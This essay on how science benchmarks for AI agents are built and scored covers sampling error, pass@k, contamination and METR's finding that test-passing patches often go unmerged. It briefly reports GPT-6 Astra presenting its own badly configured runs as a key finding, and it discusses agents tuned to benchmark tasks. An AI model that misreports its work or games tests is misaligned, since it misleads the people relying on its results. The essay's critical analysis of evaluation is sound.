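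Terminal-Bench-Science selected its tasks in more stages. Its organisers approved 464 of 920 proposals, contributors opened 386 of them for review, and 70 became tasks. These organisers too selected for difficulty. Their call for contributions said that leading models should complete only 10–20% of the tasks at release, but Opus 5 completed 30.0%.

A score at release is therefore very weak evidence of how good agents are at science. If the organisers had aimed for 50%, they would have kept easier workflows and the same agents would have scored around 50%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, from the same team, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 all score between 12 and 13 points higher than on the science tasks. The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, with almost exactly the same gaps between them, and the benchmarks differ mainly in how difficult the organisers chose to make them. Later scores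 on the same 70 tasks are more informative, because the difficulty has stayed fixed while the models have changed.

An overall score also depends on the benchmark's mix of fields. On SciWorkBench, GPT-5.6 Sol leads in biology (54.46), Opus 5 in chemistry and materials (67.59) and Qwen3.8-Max in physics (57.23). On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 beats Opus 5 in the mathematical sciences by 33.3% to 25.5% and loses in the Earth sciences by 25.0% to 45.8%, though the benchmark has only eight Earth science tasks. GPT-6 Astra passes 80.4% of attempts in the mathematical sciences but 59.6% in the life sciences, and the second number is more relevant to a biologist than the overall 68.1%.

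### Sampling error and the luck of the winner

The best agents in FrontierChallenge passed 20 of 97 tasks, or 20.6%. If we treat the 97 as a sample from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error of a pass rate p measured on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 4.1 percentage points here. A 95% interval contains every true rate from which the observed 20.6% would be less than 1.96 standard errors away. It runs from about 14% to 30%, so the true rate could be half as high again as the published one.

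Repeated attempts narrow this interval less than they seem to. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science gives GPT-6 Astra 68.1% ± 3.2. The formula gives this margin for n = 210, three attempts at each of 70 tasks. The margin is one standard error rather than a 95% interval, and it treats the 210 attempts as independent. If Astra always got the same result on all three attempts at a task, the repeats would add no information, so n would be 70 and the margin would be 5.6. The right margin for predicting its success on new tasks of the same kind is between 3.2 and 5.6, so the 95% interval extends somewhere between 6 and 11 points on either side of the score.

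The top entry on a leaderboard has a further problem, which is that it is partly there because of luck. (This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.) Suppose that twelve agents each truly pass 17% of tasks, and that each attempts its own random sample of 97. The standard error is 3.8 points. The highest of twelve independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.63 standard errors, so the best agent can be expected to show

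17% + 1.63 × 3.8 ≈ 23%.

The agents are equally good, yet the top-scoring one appears to be six points ahead. This error is largest when the agents are equal, and it disappears if one is far ahead of the rest.

Real benchmarks give every agent the same tasks, so an easy sample raises all twelve scores together and doesn't put one agent ahead of another. If half of the variance in each score comes from the shared choice of tasks, the best of the twelve is expected to score 17% + 1.63 × 3.8 × √0.5, or about 21%. But the average of the twelve becomes less reliable. With separate samples, its standard error would be 1.1 points, because twelve independent errors largely cancel. With shared tasks it is 2.8 points, and testing more agents hardly reduces it. Shared tasks are therefore better for ranking agents than for estimating how much of the work any of them can do.

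When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can measure the gap between them more precisely than comparing their totals. Suppose agent A passes 20 of 97 tasks and agent B passes 14, a gap of 6.2 percentage points. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of the gap is 5.4 points. If 12 of the tasks they passed were the same, then A passed eight that B failed, B passed two that A failed, and the standard error falls to 3.2 points. Even so, the agents differ on only ten tasks, and ten fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, so A's lead is still not convincing.

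### One success in k attempts or k successes

An agent that fails a task once may pass it on the next attempt, and a developer can report this in two very different ways. One is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, often written pass@k. The other is the share on which all k succeed, written pass^k. If an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ and its attempts are independent, these are the averages over all tasks of

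1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ and pᵢᵏ.

The table compares two hypothetical agents that both pass 50% of single attempts. The first passes every task 50% of the time. The second passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

| Attempts (k) | First agent, at least one | First agent, all | Second agent, at least one | Second agent, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
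| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 17.4% |

The same agent can look nearly perfect if one success in several attempts is enough, and nearly useless if every attempt must succeed. The single-attempt pass rate doesn't show whether an agent has the same chance on every question or reliably passes some and fails others. Real agents are closer to the second case. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 25.4% of its runs on the biology questions of Diks and colleagues. It passed 38% of the questions at least once in three attempts, and 10% all three times. If its chance had been 25.4% on every question, it would have passed 58% at least once and 2% all three times.

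Which number to use depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. One of the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks is a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. Someone with this task can let an agent try ten times and keep a proof that passes the check, so one success is enough. In the dye task, ten attempts might give ten different rate constants with nothing to show which is right, and real attempts also use up dye. A chemist who doesn't want to repeat the measurement needs an agent that succeeds every time.

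### What publication does to a benchmark

Once a benchmark's tasks are public, they may end up in training data, and developers can tune their agents to them. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI gave contamination and the design of the tests as its reasons for no longer trusting SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier models. Keeping the tasks private helps with contamination but makes flaws in the tests harder to find.

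SciWorkBench's team has published one task, but not the full data or the evaluation code. In that task, the agent gets data on ruthenium oxide catalysts and must decide which of five explanations best accounts for differences in their stability. The paper presents the benchmark as a test of judgement about evidence, but 20 of this task's 100 points are for auditing the files, and an agent gets some of them by reporting exact counts, such as 232,092 data points on 72 curves. Another 30 are for recalculating quantities to within set tolerances, so half of the credit is for careful bookkeeping and arithmetic. That may be defensible, since scientists need to know what is in their data, but nobody outside the team can check whether the other 97 tasks are similar.

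Public tasks have benefited from outside review. An outsider noticed the grading errors in CORE-Bench. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that some tests in public coding benchmarks are too strict because the original programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than any correct solution. Reviewers can't judge a benchmark without enough information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews other people's benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report on eight of them in *The Epoch Brief*. The group judged one sound and three flawed, and said it lacked the information to decide about the other four.

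Private benchmark tasks also become less private with use. Anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the tasks there, and the developer learns a little about what worked from each published score.

A compromise is to publish some tasks and hold back others of the same kind, then compare an agent's scores on the two sets. A large gap suggests tuning to the public tasks, but when the sets are small, the gap has to be very large to be distinguished from chance. Suppose an agent passes 68% of 70 public tasks and 55% of 70 hidden ones, with one attempt at each. The 13-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. With 300 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss.

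The hidden tasks must also be equally difficult, and those in new releases often are not. Epoch AI had models play the strategy game Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel, which the models know less about. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. Top human players also win more often in the sequel (an estimated 95%, against 85%), so the model's higher win rate does not mean that it plays better when it knows less. Terminal-Bench-Science will have the opposite problem, because its organisers calibrate each release against the strongest models of the time. Scores should therefore fall when version 0.2 appears, even if no developer tuned anything to version 0.1.

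### The case for training on the test

The Terminal-Bench team see tuning as the purpose of a benchmark. When they announced Terminal-Bench-Science in March 2026, they invited laboratories to optimise for its workflows. They argue in their call for contributions that the original benchmark helped to drive rapid progress in coding agents because it defined what the leading laboratories measured and worked towards, and that scientists could have the same influence by supplying tasks. They also complain that the makers of most scientific benchmarks publish a paper and then abandon the benchmark. The team plan regular releases and will retire tasks that agents have mastered or that turn out to be underspecified.

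This seems right when the task is work that somebody wants done. One of the 70 tasks is to classify 40 lakes on the surface of the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, using a summer of satellite images and a written protocol. Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks like this until it passes. If the agent has learned to apply the protocol to images, a glaciologist can give it next summer's lakes and save weeks of work, and it doesn't matter that the developer was aiming for the score. But the agent could get the same score by learning something peculiar to these 40 lakes, which would be of no use to the glaciologist. The only way to find out which it has learned is to test it on other lakes.

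A higher score on a benchmark that a developer targets is real progress to the extent that the gain also appears on work the developer did not have in view, with the scaffold and budget held fixed. For Terminal-Bench-Science, some evidence of this comes from outside science. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

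Between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench-Science tripled, from 21.4% to 63.3%, while the score on freelance projects rose by about a third. The rise in both is encouraging, because it would be surprising if the science gain came only from tuning. The gains may differ in size because developers trained more on scientific workflows or because the freelance projects depend more on design and taste. Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety may also have used different scaffolds, and the Center credits stronger scaffolds, along with better models, for part of the earlier rise.

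Oriel is much more pessimistic in *Advancing Frontier Scientific Capabilities, Today and Tomorrow*, an abstract for a July 2026 conference talk. Oriel reports that scores on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, rose from 4.6% to 59% within a year, and asserts that such gains have had limited correlation with improvements in real scientific workflows. The abstract gives no figure for the correlation, and the talk came from Turing, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. But the explanation is reasonable. Scientists spend much of their time setting up simulations, debugging, reading the literature and repeating other people's work, and benchmarks that test isolated subtasks cover little of this.

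### Work that passes the tests and is still unusable

Software offers the best evidence on whether a pass means that someone can use the result, because project maintainers decide every day which contributions to accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the model's submissions, and none was good enough to merge without changes.

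The second result rests on only four submissions, the ones out of 15 that passed the tests. None of the four was usable, but the true share of passing submissions that are usable could still be as high as 53%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The faults in those four are more informative than the count. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems, none of which the automatic grader checked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers took on the average task. The time saved is probably less than the remaining two thirds, because the agent may have passed the shorter tasks and someone also has to find the faults.

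In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They would have merged only about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. They rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the bug.

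The adjustment is necessary because maintainers are noisy graders too. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Because the sample is so small, the 68% could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted 50% anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap between tests and maintainers, which averages 24 points after the adjustment, is too large for it to matter much. METR also found that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

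The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models could not produce mergeable work. Its results are still relevant to science benchmarks, where a grader that checks only a rate constant will pass an analysis with the right value even if no colleague could follow or reuse it.

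### Judgement that checkable tasks leave out

Benchmark builders choose tasks they can check, so somebody has decided which question is worth asking before any agent starts. This is deliberate in Terminal-Bench-Science, whose organisers want people to keep choosing questions and interpreting results.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the conditions that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but the work on every task would have been rejected or needed revision.

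In one mistake especially relevant to science, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most benchmarks could not have caught this mistake. Their designers would have set the limit in advance to make the answer checkable, so the agent could not have set it too low.

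A month later, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the group's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. October's test had only 11 tasks, and if November's was similar in size, a few tasks could account for much of that gap. Still, someone choosing between the two models by their benchmark scores would have expected no difference.

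The finding that no task met the standard partly reflects how Epoch AI runs the test. Hong and colleagues dropped a task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually makes acceptable ones on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. If evaluators drop each task that agents master, the remaining tasks will always make agents look unready, however much of the job agents already do.
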